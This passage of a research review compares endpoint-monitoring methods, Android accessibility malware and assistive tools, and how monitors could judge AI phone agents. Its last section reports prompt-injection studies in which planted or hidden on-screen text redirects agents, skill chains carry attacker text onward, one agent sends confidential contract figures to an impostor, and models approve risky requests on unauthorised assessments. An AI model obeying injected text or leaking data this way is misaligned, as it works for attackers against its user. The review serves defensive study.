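RapSheet grouped the 58,096 alerts into 681 sequences. Five came from the simulated attacks, and they ranked 2nd, 5th, 10th, 15th and 16th by score. An analyst reading from the top would have read 11 false sequences before finding the last attack. The ranking, which took attack order into account, had an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.79 when the researchers multiplied the scores of all the alerts in a group regardless of order.

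The top-ranked sequence was a false alarm. An employee had compressed sensitive files on several computers and transferred them to the company's external data-hosting site. Hassan and colleagues established that this was legitimate, but the actions matched seven tactics in the right order. The graph recorded the employee's actions and their order, but not whether the company had approved them.

Some of the figures are less general than they appear. Three of the five real sequences came from slightly varied runs of the same APT29 simulation, so the test covered only three different attacks. The researchers also knew where the last real sequence was, and an analyst without that knowledge would have had no reason to stop at place 16.

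The original precision of 1.9 per cent also depends heavily on a single harmless sequence, which RapSheet ranked fourth. It contained 52,403 false alarms, or 90 per cent of all alerts. About 19 per cent of the other alerts were real. Much of the reduction in workload therefore came from grouping repeated alerts, which a simpler tool might also have done.

### Keeping a longer history

An intruder may stay in a network for weeks or months, but EDR tools commonly keep only a few days of detailed logs. Symantec's product reserved one gigabyte on each computer by default, enough for a couple of days or perhaps a week.

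RapSheet saves space by deleting parts of the graph that cannot belong to a sequence. It removes a file or connection if no alert touches it and none appears in its history. It removes a process under the same conditions, but only after the process has ended, because a running process could still cause an alert. This reduced the number of links by 63 per cent on average and by 87 per cent on the machine with the largest reduction.

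At the average rate, a computer could keep 2.7 times as much history in the same space, so a week of logs would become about 19 days. Many intrusions last longer than that. The method also assumes that the rules caught every relevant step. If one step triggered no alert, RapSheet might delete the only link between an earlier alert and a later one.

### What security teams need

In *Are we there yet?* (2023), Dong, Li and colleagues asked whether companies wanted to use provenance graphs. They interviewed ten technical managers at organisations that make or use EDR products and analysed 37 valid questionnaires from security engineers. All ten managers considered provenance-based systems more effective than conventional EDR, mainly because the graphs make alerts easier to interpret. Four had already adopted such systems.

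The main obstacle was the amount of memory and analysts' work required. One manager had tried to analyse the graphs of a customer with 1,200 computers, but each computer's graph needed 800 megabytes of memory, and the server ran out after 40. Only two of the ten managers treated accuracy as a deciding factor. The others cared more about how many alarms their analysts would have to handle and how much work each would take. From the questionnaire, Dong and colleagues derived targets of fewer than 0.1 alarms per computer per day and fewer than 50 nodes in the graph for each alarm.

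Three research systems were tested on data from more than 300 computers belonging to a security company's customers. HOLMES uses rules based on ATT&CK, while ProvDetector and UNICORN learn what normal activity looks like and report departures from it.

| System | Alarms per computer per day (target: under 0.1) | Nodes per alarm (target: under 50) |
|---|---|---|
| HOLMES | 12.1 | 81 |
| ProvDetector | 56.3 | 5 |
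| UNICORN | 0.13 | 17,853 |

None of the systems met both targets. UNICORN came close to the target for the number of alarms, but it reported the entire graph each time, and the analyst had to find the attack in it. ProvDetector's alarms were small enough to read quickly, but a company with 1,000 computers would have received more than 56,000 a day.

Dong and colleagues could not test RapSheet because some of its rules were unpublished, but RapSheet's own results allow a rough comparison. The Symantec data covered about 100 computer-days, judging by the total number of events and the daily average. All 681 sequences would be about seven per computer per day, and the top 16 would be 0.16. The graphs for the three attacks had between 6 and 20 nodes. RapSheet might therefore have come near both targets, but only with a cut-off that its researchers could choose because they knew which sequences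 were attacks. Even at the target of 0.1 alarms per computer per day, a company with 10,000 computers would still have to handle 1,000 alarms a day.

### What commercial products did in MITRE's tests

MITRE regularly tests commercial EDR products against simulated attacks and publishes the results for each step with little interpretation, so vendors have supplied their own generous readings. CrowdStrike claimed complete detection coverage of the 20 steps in one evaluation, but its product had missed 22 of the 174 smaller steps that made them up. In *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data to find out how well products could follow whole attacks.

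For the 2022 round, the researchers drew graphs of the causal links between attack steps and checked which steps each product had recorded. In 25 of 30 products, the recorded steps were enough to keep the attack on each computer connected. Because the researchers supplied the links themselves, this shows that most products collected the necessary data but is weaker evidence that the products used it.

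Tests of blocking give more direct evidence. In each of the first two tests, 21 of 22 products stopped the attack. MITRE then split another attack, which it had run continuously when testing detection, into four separate blocking tests. In these, 16, 12, 15 and 20 products succeeded. The test with only 12 successes had just two steps, both of which copied system information, as an administrator might. Shen and colleagues conclude that isolated steps don't provide strong enough evidence for a product to respond. This is plausible, but several of the separate tests also used stealthier techniques, so isolation may account for only part of the drop.

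Waiting for a longer sequence can let an attack progress. In one test, an attacker logged in, then downloaded and ran a malicious program that contacted an outside server. Shen and colleagues considered the attacker's intention evident by that point, but only about half of the products had blocked the attack. Most of the others acted later, while the program was already collecting information about the system. The researchers also found no evidence that products used what they had observed on one computer to protect another.

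Recording an action is much easier than judging it. Products recorded 95 per cent of the steps in which an attacker collected email, but raised alerts for only 37.5 per cent of the steps they recorded, probably because reading email is so ordinary. MITRE's published data also didn't include the number of false alarms, so a product that raised an alert for every action would have looked excellent in the detection results. High coverage in these tests therefore doesn't show that an analyst could work with the product.

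### What Windows telemetry leaves out

The quality of a provenance graph depends on the events used to build it. Most academic systems use detailed logs of every request programs make to the operating system, often on Linux. Commercial EDR products keep a much more compact record, known as telemetry. *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when researchers build graphs from this record instead.

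The product they used, Carbon Black, records that a program accessed a file, but not how much it read or wrote, or when it finished. Its logs can therefore suggest causal links that never existed. Suppose program 1 writes to file A, then reads file B, which is confidential, and program 2 then reads file A. Nothing from file B can have reached program 2, because program 1 had finished writing to file A before it opened file B, which a detailed log would show.

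The EDR record shows only that program 1 accessed both files and that program 2 accessed file A. Program 1 may have gone back to file A and copied the confidential data into it. This remains possible until program 1 ends, so the graph must include a path from file B to program 2. When Liu and colleagues tried treating each access as a single moment, they lost real links when tracing attacks backward.

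Windows makes the problem worse because many of its basic functions run as separate programs, and the log records other programs' contact with them. In the researchers' data, one instance of a Windows service had links to more than 1,900 processes. If the graph treats every message to such a service as a possible cause of every later message from it, unrelated programs appear connected. Windows programs also look up their settings in a shared database, the registry, and each lookup adds to the graph.

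Liu and colleagues measured the effect with a simulated attack over several days on a small network. Four graduate students used the Windows workstations for their normal work, and the network also had a Linux file server and a Windows server that managed logins. The graph of the attack had 33 nodes for the Linux server, 3,173 for the Windows server and 24,124 for one workstation. The two servers had roughly comparable workloads, but the attacker did different things on each, so this single comparison doesn't establish a general hundredfold ratio between the operating systems.

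The researchers then applied four filters:

- They ignored 80 Windows services after checking that each contact with them was independent of the others. The built-in antivirus program, which communicates with every process, was one.
- For services that do pass information on, such as the file explorer, they followed only links within two seconds of each other.
- They merged files and settings with similar names and locations.
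- They removed files and settings that only one process had used.

Together, the filters removed between 91 and 98 per cent of the links in the Windows graphs. The Windows server's graph shrank from 3,173 nodes to 248, and the largest workstation graph from 24,124 to 527. Every step of the attack remained present and connected. The filtered graphs were still hard to display. Even the smallest had 130 nodes, well above the 50 that security engineers had asked for. Liu and colleagues developed and tested the filters on the same attack, so the filters might remove an important link from the graph of another attack.

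For RapSheet, Hassan and colleagues had to add records of messages between Windows programs, because without them the graphs of many attacks split into disconnected parts. Liu and colleagues, however, had to remove many such messages because they connected almost everything. A monitor needs the messages that carry an attack forward, but the log does not mark which ones those are.

Either choice could cause problems for assistive tools. A screen reader interacts with every program its user opens, so in this kind of graph it would probably look like a busy Windows service, linked to alerts it had nothing to do with. The 80 ignored services all belong to the operating system, so an independently developed screen reader would not qualify for the list. If an analyst added it anyway, the graph might no longer show malware that used the same means of access.

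### Detectors outside the laboratory

Other recent systems look for unusual activity in the graph instead of matching attack rules. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues reimplemented eight leading ones and judged them not viable for practical deployment, although earlier studies had reported nearly perfect results for them.

Two studies from 2026 help explain the gap. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on data from the customers of a large technology company. On an attack that had taken over more than 2,000 cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency, their average AUROC was 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On a long-running theft of information, it was 0.57. The intruder in that case had arrived before any detector was in place, so the record of "normal" activity already included the attack.

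The detector Nodlink did much better than the others, with scores of 0.92 and 0.94. It compares the text of commands and file names, and the attackers' commands looked very different from the usual ones. But on the mining attack it produced nearly 40,000 false alarms from one computer. These came from only 321 distinct programs and other items, because the same program often ran many times. Xiao and colleagues found that grouping similar processes could reduce an analyst's work by two thirds, but they leave the question of how to filter out false alarms without hiding attacks to future research.

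Their study found that, for two of the detectors, about half of the false alarms came from activities that were present but rare in the training data. Others came from new behaviour, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting. When the researchers trained the detectors on one user's computer and tested them on another, the average AUROC fell by 0.27. Few people in most workplaces use switch control or a screen reader, so a detector trained on their colleagues' computers could easily mistake their way of working for an intrusion.

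The other study, *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026), examines how researchers calculate such scores. A detector called ThreaTrace had a precision of 93.8 per cent on one dataset under its own scoring method. It had raised 994 alarms, and only seven were on items that its answer key listed as part of the attack. The scoring method also gave credit for attack items within two links of an alarm, and so counted 12,847 successful detections. An alarm near an attack might help an analyst find it, but in a similar check on another detector, Moon and colleagues found that comparable harmless items were often near attack items too.

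They also found that four of nine published programs used the test answers to choose the version or settings whose results they reported. For two detectors on two datasets, removing this advantage lowered scores by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, but didn't change which detector did better.

A good ranking may not help an analyst who has to respond as events happen. RapSheet ranked its sequences after the week was over. In one of Moon and colleagues' simulations, a limit of ten alerts caused the system to discard both alerts about the real attack, because earlier alerts had filled the queue. A higher limit recovered them. In another, the system kept both attacks with a limit of ten but lost both with a limit of five. The detector had identified the attacks each time, so the losses came from limited capacity.

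*TPPR* (Sheng, 2025) replaces the fixed order of tactics with patterns learned from reports of past attacks. It reduced one graph from 700,000 links to 20 while keeping 91 per cent of the important attack nodes. A graph that small would be easy to read, but the missing 9 per cent could include the step needed to understand the others, and patterns from past attacks may fit a new kind of attack poorly.

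### Where sequences fail

Slow attacks are difficult to piece together because their early steps may be deleted from the log before the later ones occur. RapSheet's compression delays this loss but cannot recover events from before monitoring began, as in the information theft that Xiao and colleagues studied. Steps can also be missing from the sequence when an attack spreads to another computer, and the RapSheet experiments analysed each computer separately.

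Missing steps also lower a sequence's score, even when the log still connects the remaining steps. In the example with three alerts, the score fell from 594 to 66 when no rule matched the folder listing. If the log had also lost the causal links, the remaining alerts would have been scored separately, at 6 and 11. A low score may therefore mean that a program is harmless or that the monitor recorded only part of what it did.

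For the capabilities considered here, the most serious limit of these graphs is the kind of event they record. The telemetry that Liu and colleagues describe covers files, scripts, settings, network connections, the start and end of processes, and contact between processes. It includes no event for reading a text field or pressing a button. If a program transfers money by operating a bank's website in the user's own browser, the log may show little more than the browser connecting to the bank, as it would if the user made the payment. A record of contact between the program and the browser might reveal that they interacted, but a screen reader would leave a similar record.

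None of these evaluations tested accessibility automation, and nearly all their data came from desktop computers and servers, so they don't show how often a graph would miss misuse of accessibility features. A monitor could in principle add interface actions to the graph as separate events and trace whether text from a banking screen reached an outside server. Without such events, a low score from an EDR system is weak evidence that a program with these capabilities is safe.

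## What separates assistive from malicious automation in behaviour?

Endpoint logs don't record each time a program reads a text field or presses a button in another app. Even if a monitor did record these actions, telling trojans from screen readers would still require knowing which actions are typical of each. Huang, Backes and Bugiel, in *A11y and Privacy don’t have to be mutually exclusive*, looked for such differences in 95 Android apps with accessibility services. Five of the apps helped disabled people, 55 were malware, and 35 were "utility" apps, such as password managers and battery savers, which use accessibility services for some other purpose that the user wants.

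### The apps in between

Among Play Store apps that use accessibility services, utilities are far more common than assistive tools. Diao and colleagues found 337 such apps and classified the reasons developers gave for using the services. Only 11 apps mentioned users with disabilities. The most common purpose, at 31 per cent, was to read notifications, mainly for home screens, lock screens and status bars. Another 18 per cent stopped background processes. To do this, a battery saver opens the phone's settings and presses "Force stop" for another app. Others filled in passwords, detected which app was in the foreground or installed apps automatically.

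Diao and colleagues count all of these uses as misuse because Google's documentation reserved accessibility services for helping disabled users. They define misuse as breaking that policy, and accept that it need not be malicious. Their classification also relies on developers' own descriptions, about 19 per cent of which were too vague to classify. Even so, a monitor that sorts programs into "assistive" and "malicious" has no correct category for most of the legitimate apps in this collection.

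The monitor can instead look at six aspects of a program's behaviour. The table shows what to expect from the three running examples.

| Signal | Switch-control tool | AI phone agent | Banking trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps observed | Every app the user opens | Those the task needs, or all of them | Usually all of them |
| Apps selected | None in particular | Those the task calls for | Banks, wallets and authenticators |
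| User's request | A switch press for each selection or recorded gesture | One instruction for many actions | None, or a request for something else |
| What the user notices | The tool highlights each item first | Depends on the product | Little, if an overlay covers the screen |
| Data sent out | None needed for scanning | Screen contents, if the model is remote | Stolen information |
| Removal | No reason to prevent it | No reason to prevent it | Often blocked |

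### How many apps the program observes

All the assistive services in Huang and colleagues' sample watched every app, so doing this does not by itself suggest spying. The counts below are for services, since one app can contain several.

| Configuration | Assistive (8 services) | Utility (36) | Malware (57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives events from all apps | 8 (100%) | 24 (67%) | 49 (86%) |
| Can retrieve window contents | 6 (75%) | 30 (83%) | 42 (74%) |
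| Both | 6 (75%) | 20 (56%) | 34 (60%) |

Finding that a service listens to all apps would multiply the odds that it is malware rather than an assistive tool by 0.86, making malware slightly less likely. It would multiply the odds that the service is malware rather than a utility app by 1.3. Eight assistive services are too few for a precise estimate, but neither figure would justify an alert.

The ability to retrieve window contents is not much more useful for identifying malware. In a master's thesis at Addis Ababa University, *Investigating Malicious Capabilities of Android Malwares that Utilize Accessibility Services*, Fekadu (2025) found it in 174 of 199 malware samples (87 per cent), compared with 59 per cent of Diao and colleagues' Play Store services. The collections come from different sources and years, but if they were comparable, the presence of this capability would multiply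 the odds of malware by only about 1.5.

### Which apps it selects

A trojan's configuration file rarely reveals its targets. Only eight of the 57 malware services in Huang and colleagues' sample listed particular apps, and six of those eight also listed the malware itself. Most malware receives events from every app and uses its own code to pick out its targets. It may store their names in scrambled form, or download the code for an attack only after finding the target app on the phone.

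Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *DVa*, built a system that reveals these targets by making them appear to be present. DVa starts with a program that a scanner has already identified as malware, and analyses it in three stages:

1. To find the targeted apps, DVa runs the malware on a test phone. When the malware checks which apps the phone has, DVa supplies answers from a database of about 37,000 popular apps. It also generates the accessibility events that would occur if a user opened them, and records how the malware responds.
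2. To find the kinds of abuse, DVa traces what the malware's code can do after each event and compares this with models of seven kinds of abuse. For example, reading a banking app's screen and then pressing buttons matches an automatic transaction. Other models cover the theft of passwords and authentication codes, the hiding of notifications, and ransom screens.
3. To find out whether the malware resists removal, DVa opens the relevant settings screens and records what the malware does.

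Xu and colleagues tested DVa on 20 samples that they had also analysed by hand, two from each of ten common malware families. It found 206 of the 220 targeted apps (94 per cent) and named none wrongly. It correctly identified 53 of 55 instances of the seven kinds of abuse, with one false report, and all 55 instances of resistance to removal. DVa may do somewhat worse on unfamiliar malware, because every sample in the test had a published industry report and a server that still responded, and the researchers had used similar reports to define the kinds of abuse.

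They also ran FlowDroid, a general tool for tracing how data moves through Android apps, on the same samples. It flagged 13,680 code paths as possible accessibility abuse, compared with DVa's 2,327. Of FlowDroid's results, 85 per cent were wrong, and it could not identify any of the targeted apps. The same reading and clicking can serve many purposes, so a monitor needs to identify the app in which they take place.

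In a larger run, Xu and colleagues examined 9,850 samples that at least five antivirus engines had flagged. DVa found targets for 4,291 of them. These samples targeted 215 apps, including 159 banking apps. Of the samples with known targets, 83 per cent targeted banking apps and 70 per cent targeted at least one of five authenticator apps. A fairly short list of sensitive apps would therefore include at least one target for most of these samples.

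Code written specially for a banking app is a better sign of malware than activity in that app, because people who use Switch Access also have bank accounts. Switch Access scans the buttons in a banking app in much the same way as those in a calculator, whereas the malware had an average of 13.9 abuse routines for each app it targeted. The techniques in these routines used about 19 types of call to examine the screen and two to act on it. The calls that examined the screen also varied more between categories of target, so a monitor that recorded only taps would miss the more distinctive part of the behaviour. Some legitimate programs also treat particular apps differently, such as a company's test tool with detailed instructions for the company's own banking app, so the monitor should take into account who wrote the instructions and why.

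### Whether the user asked for the action

Huang and colleagues found that assistive and malicious services differ most clearly in how a service's trigger relates to the action that follows. In most of the assistive tools they examined, a finger movement, spoken command, facial gesture or key press led to the action the user wanted. Of the six malicious uses they describe, three began as soon as the user turned on the service. The other three followed a user action but produced a result the user would not expect. For instance, opening an app might bring up a fake login page, or clicking an advertisement might install a program.

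The monitor needs data on both the trigger and the result of an action. One speech-to-text tool also started automatically, but only to display a shortcut button. Switch Access and a trojan might both press "Install" in the same dialog, but with Switch Access, the user selected the button.

Android does not record the connection between a user's trigger, such as a nod or spoken word, and the click it leads to. Each app detects its own trigger, so the system may register only the click. The five-second rule in MITRE's entry on input injection is a poor substitute for such a record when people operate the phone without touching it. A log of switch presses and recognised commands would be much better evidence, provided the suspected program could not write to it.

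An AI phone agent may act several minutes and dozens of taps after the user's request, so timing is of little help. The monitor has to judge whether the action belongs to the task.

### Whether the user can notice it

Switch Access highlights an item before the user selects it, and a screen reader reads the screen's contents aloud. Many of the trojans described earlier, by contrast, covered the screen while they worked. In the DVa study, more than half of the samples that targeted banking apps (1,930 of 3,579) could hide or delete notifications, which might prevent a customer from learning about a transfer. The study did not examine overlays that malware displays without using accessibility functions, so it doesn't measure all concealment.

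Diao and colleagues found that reading notifications is common among legitimate apps. Deleting a bank's alert immediately after a payment is much harder to explain as legitimate behaviour.

Running in the background is a weaker sign. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Abuse Accessibility Features* (2025) lists it as evidence to collect, but assistive tools also work in the background while the user is in another app, so the entry lets an organisation mark this behaviour as expected for approved tools. Visibility also depends on the user, since a blind person may not notice a program pressing a button without spoken feedback, even when nothing covers the screen.

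### Where the data goes

In Huang and colleagues' sample, a screen reader sent text to the phone's audio system, and a voice-control tool entered text into the app where the user was editing. Malware that eavesdropped on the screen sent what it captured over the network.

Some legitimate programs also send data off the device, including AI phone agents that use remote models. McAfee Safe Family, a parental-control app in the sample, sent records of web and app use to the company's server so that parents could supervise several devices. A monitor must therefore check who receives the data and whether the user agreed to share it.

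Automation can be malicious even if it sends little or no data. Of the six malicious uses, only eavesdropping immediately resulted in data being sent. A trojan that makes a transfer by pressing buttons in the victim's banking app can leave most of the communication to the bank's own software. MITRE ATT&CK's 2025 entry lets analysts set a minimum amount of outgoing data for an alert, but a high minimum would miss the theft of a password, which takes up only a few bytes, even though the rule is meant to find such thefts. The entry also lets analysts set a maximum delay between reading the screen and sending data, which may be more useful for detecting small thefts.

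### Whether it resists removal

In its third stage, DVa opens the settings pages where a user would uninstall the malware or turn off its accessibility service. If the malware immediately presses Back or Home, the user cannot complete the removal. Of the 9,850 samples, 92 per cent stopped the user from revoking accessibility access, and about the same share blocked attempts to inspect or uninstall the app. About 89 per cent interfered with the phone's protection settings.

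Only 19 per cent of the malware blocked the power-off menu, and 2 per cent gained device administrator status, which gives an app extra control over the phone. Xu and colleagues suggest that malware developers avoid these methods because they attract attention from users and antivirus software. A monitor that checked only the list of device administrators would miss nearly all of this malware.

A revised MITRE analytic, recorded in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's changelog, looks for a sequence in which an app has a form of control that could resist removal, the user opens a page for managing or uninstalling apps, and something immediately takes the user away from that page or makes the removal fail. This is much more specific than looking for any program that presses Back, which would also match Switch Access, since it has to press Back whenever its user selects that command.

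Some legitimate apps also resist removal. Huang and colleagues list protection against uninstallation among the functions of utility apps, and a parent may not want a child to remove a parental-control app. To recognise such exceptions, the monitor would need information about who is responsible for the phone. There is no similar reason for an assistive tool that works only for its user to resist removal.

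The 92 per cent figure also has no counterpart for legitimate apps, because Xu and colleagues did not run a comparison group. Some of the samples they collected were not malware. DVa found no targets for 945 samples, and dead servers did not explain these failures. The researchers checked ten of the 945 by hand and found that six were ordinary utility apps, such as file managers. The percentages for resistance to removal cover the whole collection, so the share among malware may be slightly different. Resistance to removal is probably rare among assistive tools, but the likelihood ratio remains unknown. DVa's tests average 110 seconds per sample, so an app store could estimate the ratio by running similar checks on legitimate apps.

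### How MITRE combines the signals

MITRE's detection strategy for accessibility abuse, DET0697, uses several of these signals together. The May 2026 version of the entry tells analysts to correlate three kinds of evidence:

- a trace from app testing which shows that a service receives events from more than a set number of apps, including some on a list of sensitive apps
- network traffic, where the organisation has equipment that can inspect it
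- the permissions that the app requests and holds.

An analyst should raise an alert if a sequence of events or a change of state does not fit the normal behaviour of the device or app, the organisation's approved policy, or the user's expected actions.

The trace alone would flag any general screen reader. Permissions do little to prevent this, because a trojan has the same accessibility access. A sudden series of new permissions just after the user turns on the service would be more informative. Network traffic helps more, since a screen reader that produces speech on the phone does not need to send the text anywhere.

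The approved policy is the most direct way to correct false alerts. The 2025 version, like the rule for input injection, includes a list of approved assistive tools. But someone who installs an unusual switch-control app on their own phone has no administrator to add it to a list. An AI phone agent could also match all three kinds of evidence while checking a balance at the user's request, and only the policy or knowledge of the user's task would then prevent a false alert.

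The strategy can also miss malware because it relies on breadth. Eight of the 57 malicious services in Huang and colleagues' sample listened only to specified apps, so they might stay below the threshold.

The 2025 version described a more specific sequence in which an app gained accessibility access, received many events, interacted with text fields or other sensitive elements, possibly displayed an overlay, and soon afterwards stored or sent data. The newer wording no longer mentions overlays, but it is stricter about evidence. Like the entry on input injection, it warns analysts not to infer unobserved activity from management records alone.

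For example, a company's inventory might show that an employee's phone has an app with accessibility access, while a network log shows the phone contacting an unfamiliar server. These records do not prove that the app read a banking screen or sent its contents to the server. Another app may have made the connection. Even a trace from app testing shows only what the program did on the test device, so an analyst who combines it with traffic from the employee's phone may describe a sequence that never happened. MITRE gives no error rates for either version, and each organisation must choose its own thresholds.

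### What a classifier can learn from malware alone

Fekadu used machine learning to recognise accessibility abuse from sequences of calls in an app's code. TinyBERT, a small language model that takes the order of the calls into account, was 97.7 per cent accurate. XGBoost, a decision-tree method applied here to weighted counts of the terms in each sequence, was 90.4 per cent accurate.

Every sequence in the study came from malware, and the models only had to decide whether it eavesdropped on content, manipulated the interface or blocked the user's access to something. They have no category for harmless behaviour, so they would give a sequence from a screen reader one of the three malicious labels. The study's figures therefore do not measure how well the models separate malware from legitimate apps, and they include no false-alarm rate.

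The seven-point gap also makes the comparison between the models look clearer than it is. Fekadu labelled 134 sequences by hand, then expanded the dataset to 1,497 by finding similar ones in 121 malware samples and giving them the same labels. A manual check covered 5 per cent of the additions. Because a similarity measure assigned most of the labels, TinyBERT may partly have learned to reproduce that measure. The original 207 malware samples had only 78 different package names, so many were probably variants of the same app. Closely related sequences could then have appeared in both the training and test data, which would raise the scores.

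XGBoost recognised 67 per cent of the sequences that blocked access and TinyBERT 96 per cent. This one result suggests that the order of calls might matter. Blocking access often means responding to a particular screen by sending the user elsewhere, and a count of terms may lose that connection. But the models differed in more than their treatment of order, so a fairer test would give TinyBERT the same calls in scrambled order. It would also include assistive tools, utility apps and AI agents.

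Even that test would reveal the base rate only if the apps came from the population that the monitor examines. Huang and colleagues collected their three groups of apps separately, so their 11-to-1 ratio of malicious to assistive apps reflects how they searched. Fekadu's data contain only malware, and Diao and colleagues studied only the Play Store.

A collection of apps shared on Twitter comes closer to a real mixture of benign and malicious apps, but the share judged malicious depends heavily on definitions. Fekadu cites a study by Ichioka and colleagues in which 960 of 32,068 apps used accessibility services and 79 of those, or about 8 per cent, were malware. In the same group's count described earlier, which relied on a single scanner's verdict, the suspicious share was 52.8 per cent. A monitor that took its base rate from that count would start with an estimate more than six times as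 high as one that used the 8 per cent figure.

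## How should a monitor judge an AI agent that holds these capabilities?

A monitor has to judge an AI phone agent task by task, and sometimes step by step. A message the agent reads during a task can make it start working for the message's author instead of its user, with no change to its code or permissions. A trojan works for its operators from the moment the victim installs it, so a monitor needs to recognise it only once.

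### The capability set of a trojan

Phone agents can have the same three capabilities as a banking trojan, but not all agents read the screen in the same way. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, distinguish agents that look at screenshots, agents that read the accessibility tree or a similar description of the layout, and hybrids that do both. An agent that reads the tree picks an element, such as a button, and presses it, while one that works from screenshots usually sends a tap to a position on the screen.

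Many independent agents run on a separate computer and operate the phone through Android's debugging interface for developers. Four of the five independent agents in the same study work from screenshots alone, so, like ByteDance's Doubao, they may not appear in a list of enabled accessibility services. A monitor on the phone may detect an agent's taps but not the user's request, which stays on the computer.

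### When the purpose changes during a task

Deivasigamani and colleagues measured how often on-screen text could redirect agents running on two models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. They gave the agents ordinary tasks, such as summarising a grocery list or reporting a contact's details, and planted an instruction in something the agent would read. In most tests, the instruction was to open the phone's settings, find the build number (which identifies the software version) and include it in the answer. An attack succeeded only if the agent revealed the number.

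| Framework | Success rate with Gemma 4 | Success rate with Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 0.822 | 0.544 |
| Mobile-Use | 0.750 | 0.150 |

The MobileRun averages include an attack that the researchers couldn't try on Mobile-Use. MobileRun can give its planning component a written guide to a particular app, and they altered one of these guides. The attack worked in all 20 trials. Without it, MobileRun's averages would be about 0.80 and 0.49, so the attack explains only a little of the difference between the frameworks.

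Instructions worked best when they were part of what the user had asked the agent to read. In MobileRun, an instruction inside the grocery list succeeded in 90 per cent of trials with both Gemma and Qwen. One in an overlay from an unrelated app succeeded in 50 per cent with Gemma and 5 per cent with Qwen. This makes sense, because the agent has to read the list to summarise it but can ignore the overlay.

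In another test, an app put the instruction in the accessibility tree but did not display it, so a person would have seen nothing unusual. The most resistant pairing, Mobile-Use with Qwen, began to follow this instruction in four of five trials and completed it in two. Giving MobileRun screenshots as well as the tree lowered the attack's average success rate in three of four comparisons and raised it slightly in the other, so adding screenshots helps but is not a reliable defence.

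The experiment did not test financial transactions, and an agent might be more reluctant to obey a planted request for money than one involving a harmless build number. But the experiment shows that an agent's purpose can change without any change in its permissions.

Deivasigamani and colleagues set out four security goals for agents of this kind:

- **Intent integrity:** the agent keeps to the user's original objective, and text that it reads does not redefine the task.
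- **Separation of data from instructions:** the agent treats the contents of apps as information, unless the user has explicitly authorised them as a source of instructions.
- **Provenance awareness:** the agent keeps track of which app and which part of the screen a piece of text came from before using it in its reasoning, memory or plans.
- **Action authorization:** the agent takes only the actions that the user's request requires, and rejects unrelated ones.

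A monitor can check the last of these by comparing each proposed action with the request. Provenance is harder to reconstruct afterwards because the model receives both the user's words and the text on the screen as ordinary language, so someone has to label the text when it enters the system. The researchers recommend such labels, along with a check before the agent moves to an app unrelated to its task, but have tested neither.

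### Instructions that pass from one skill to another

Provenance matters even more when an agent has several skills installed, because text that one skill fetches can affect how the agent uses the next. Li and colleagues built a program called KnotScryer to find such routes before anyone runs the agent. It links two skills only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The second skill can accept the type of data that the first one produces.
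2. The agent sees the first skill's output. A private log that the skill keeps for itself does not count.
3. The agent can supply the second skill's input. A skill that needs a login token the agent doesn't have fails this condition.
4. Evidence in the skills' own files supports the claims about what the agent can see and supply.

KnotScryer then searches the links for dangerous chains, such as one that could let private data leave the device or let text from a stranger cause code to run. It drops a chain if any step removes the dangerous content or requires explicit authorization. It also simulates passing a marker along each remaining chain, and asks a language model whether one plausible task could involve all the steps.

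Li and colleagues applied KnotScryer to 13,598 skills that had passed the ClawHub registry's security review, and found 612 chains. SkillReact, which ignored data flow, had flagged far more pairs in a much smaller collection. To test the chains, Li and colleagues planted text where the first skill would fetch it and gave the agent a task that needed only that skill. An attack counted as successful if it reached the last skill. The rates given earlier, 85.6 per cent for KnotScryer's chains and 16.5 per cent for chains chosen by matching risk labels, come from tests with GLM-5.1. Chains chosen by matching data types succeeded in 18.2 per cent of tests. Across three models and three agent frameworks, KnotScryer's chains succeeded in 79.2 per cent of tests.

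The comparison is not entirely even because the methods' chains came from different sets of skills. The chains for the two simpler methods were random samples from a subset of 1,062 popular skills, because the full collection would have produced too many to handle. KnotScryer's 85.6 per cent comes from the full collection, after the language model removed implausible chains. In the subset, KnotScryer found only 13 chains, though each worked on at least one framework.

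KnotScryer's strict conditions make each warning more reliable but also seem to exclude many real dangers. When the researchers dropped the condition that the agent must see the first skill's output, the program found 126 chains among the popular skills, and 40 per cent of the tests on them succeeded. That implies at least 50 working chains, compared with the 13 found with all the conditions in place. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how many chains their method misses.

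In one demonstration, an agent had one skill for reading email and another for sending it. The user asked the agent to check the inbox and "handle what's needed". One email, from an attacker posing as a business partner, asked for information about an audit, and the agent replied with confidential contract amounts. When the researchers removed the sending skill and repeated the test, the agent refused to send anything. The attacker knew which skills the user had installed, which a real attacker might not know. The user's vague request also made the attack easier, because the agent could interpret it as permission to answer.

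### Measuring what the agent changed

An agent's description of its actions may not show whether it did something harmful, so SCR-Bench, the set of tests behind *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, counts an attack as successful only if it changes the state of the simulated environment. In the tests where one skill finds a target and another acts on it, the second skill must also change the target that the first found, so using both skills for unrelated purposes does not count.

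The *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* paper divides the risk of a path through several skills into two parts:

risk of a path = probability that the agent follows it × probability of harm if it does

KnotScryer identifies paths that exist, but the risk also depends on the model and the task. If an agent follows a path in half of its tasks and the path causes harm one time in ten, the risk of harm is 5 per cent per task. A monitor can use a list of such paths to decide where to watch, and records of actual changes to decide whether something went wrong.

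Another part of SCR-Bench tests whether agents confuse advice with permission. Ten models decided whether to approve risky requests in 118 cases, in areas such as finance, privacy and staff management. On average, they approved 15.7 per cent when the accompanying material was unrelated to the request and 27.0 per cent when it described a related task. They approved 34.0 per cent when another skill had supplied a favourable assessment but not formal authorization. Kimi-K2's approval rate rose from 47.3 to 88.4 per cent, while GPT-5.4's fell from 9.5 to 7.3 per cent.

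A monitor that uses a language model might make the same mistake, for example by treating the words "low risk" in a log as the user's consent. A designer can reduce this danger by storing what the user permitted separately from what other programs concluded.

### One payment, two reasons

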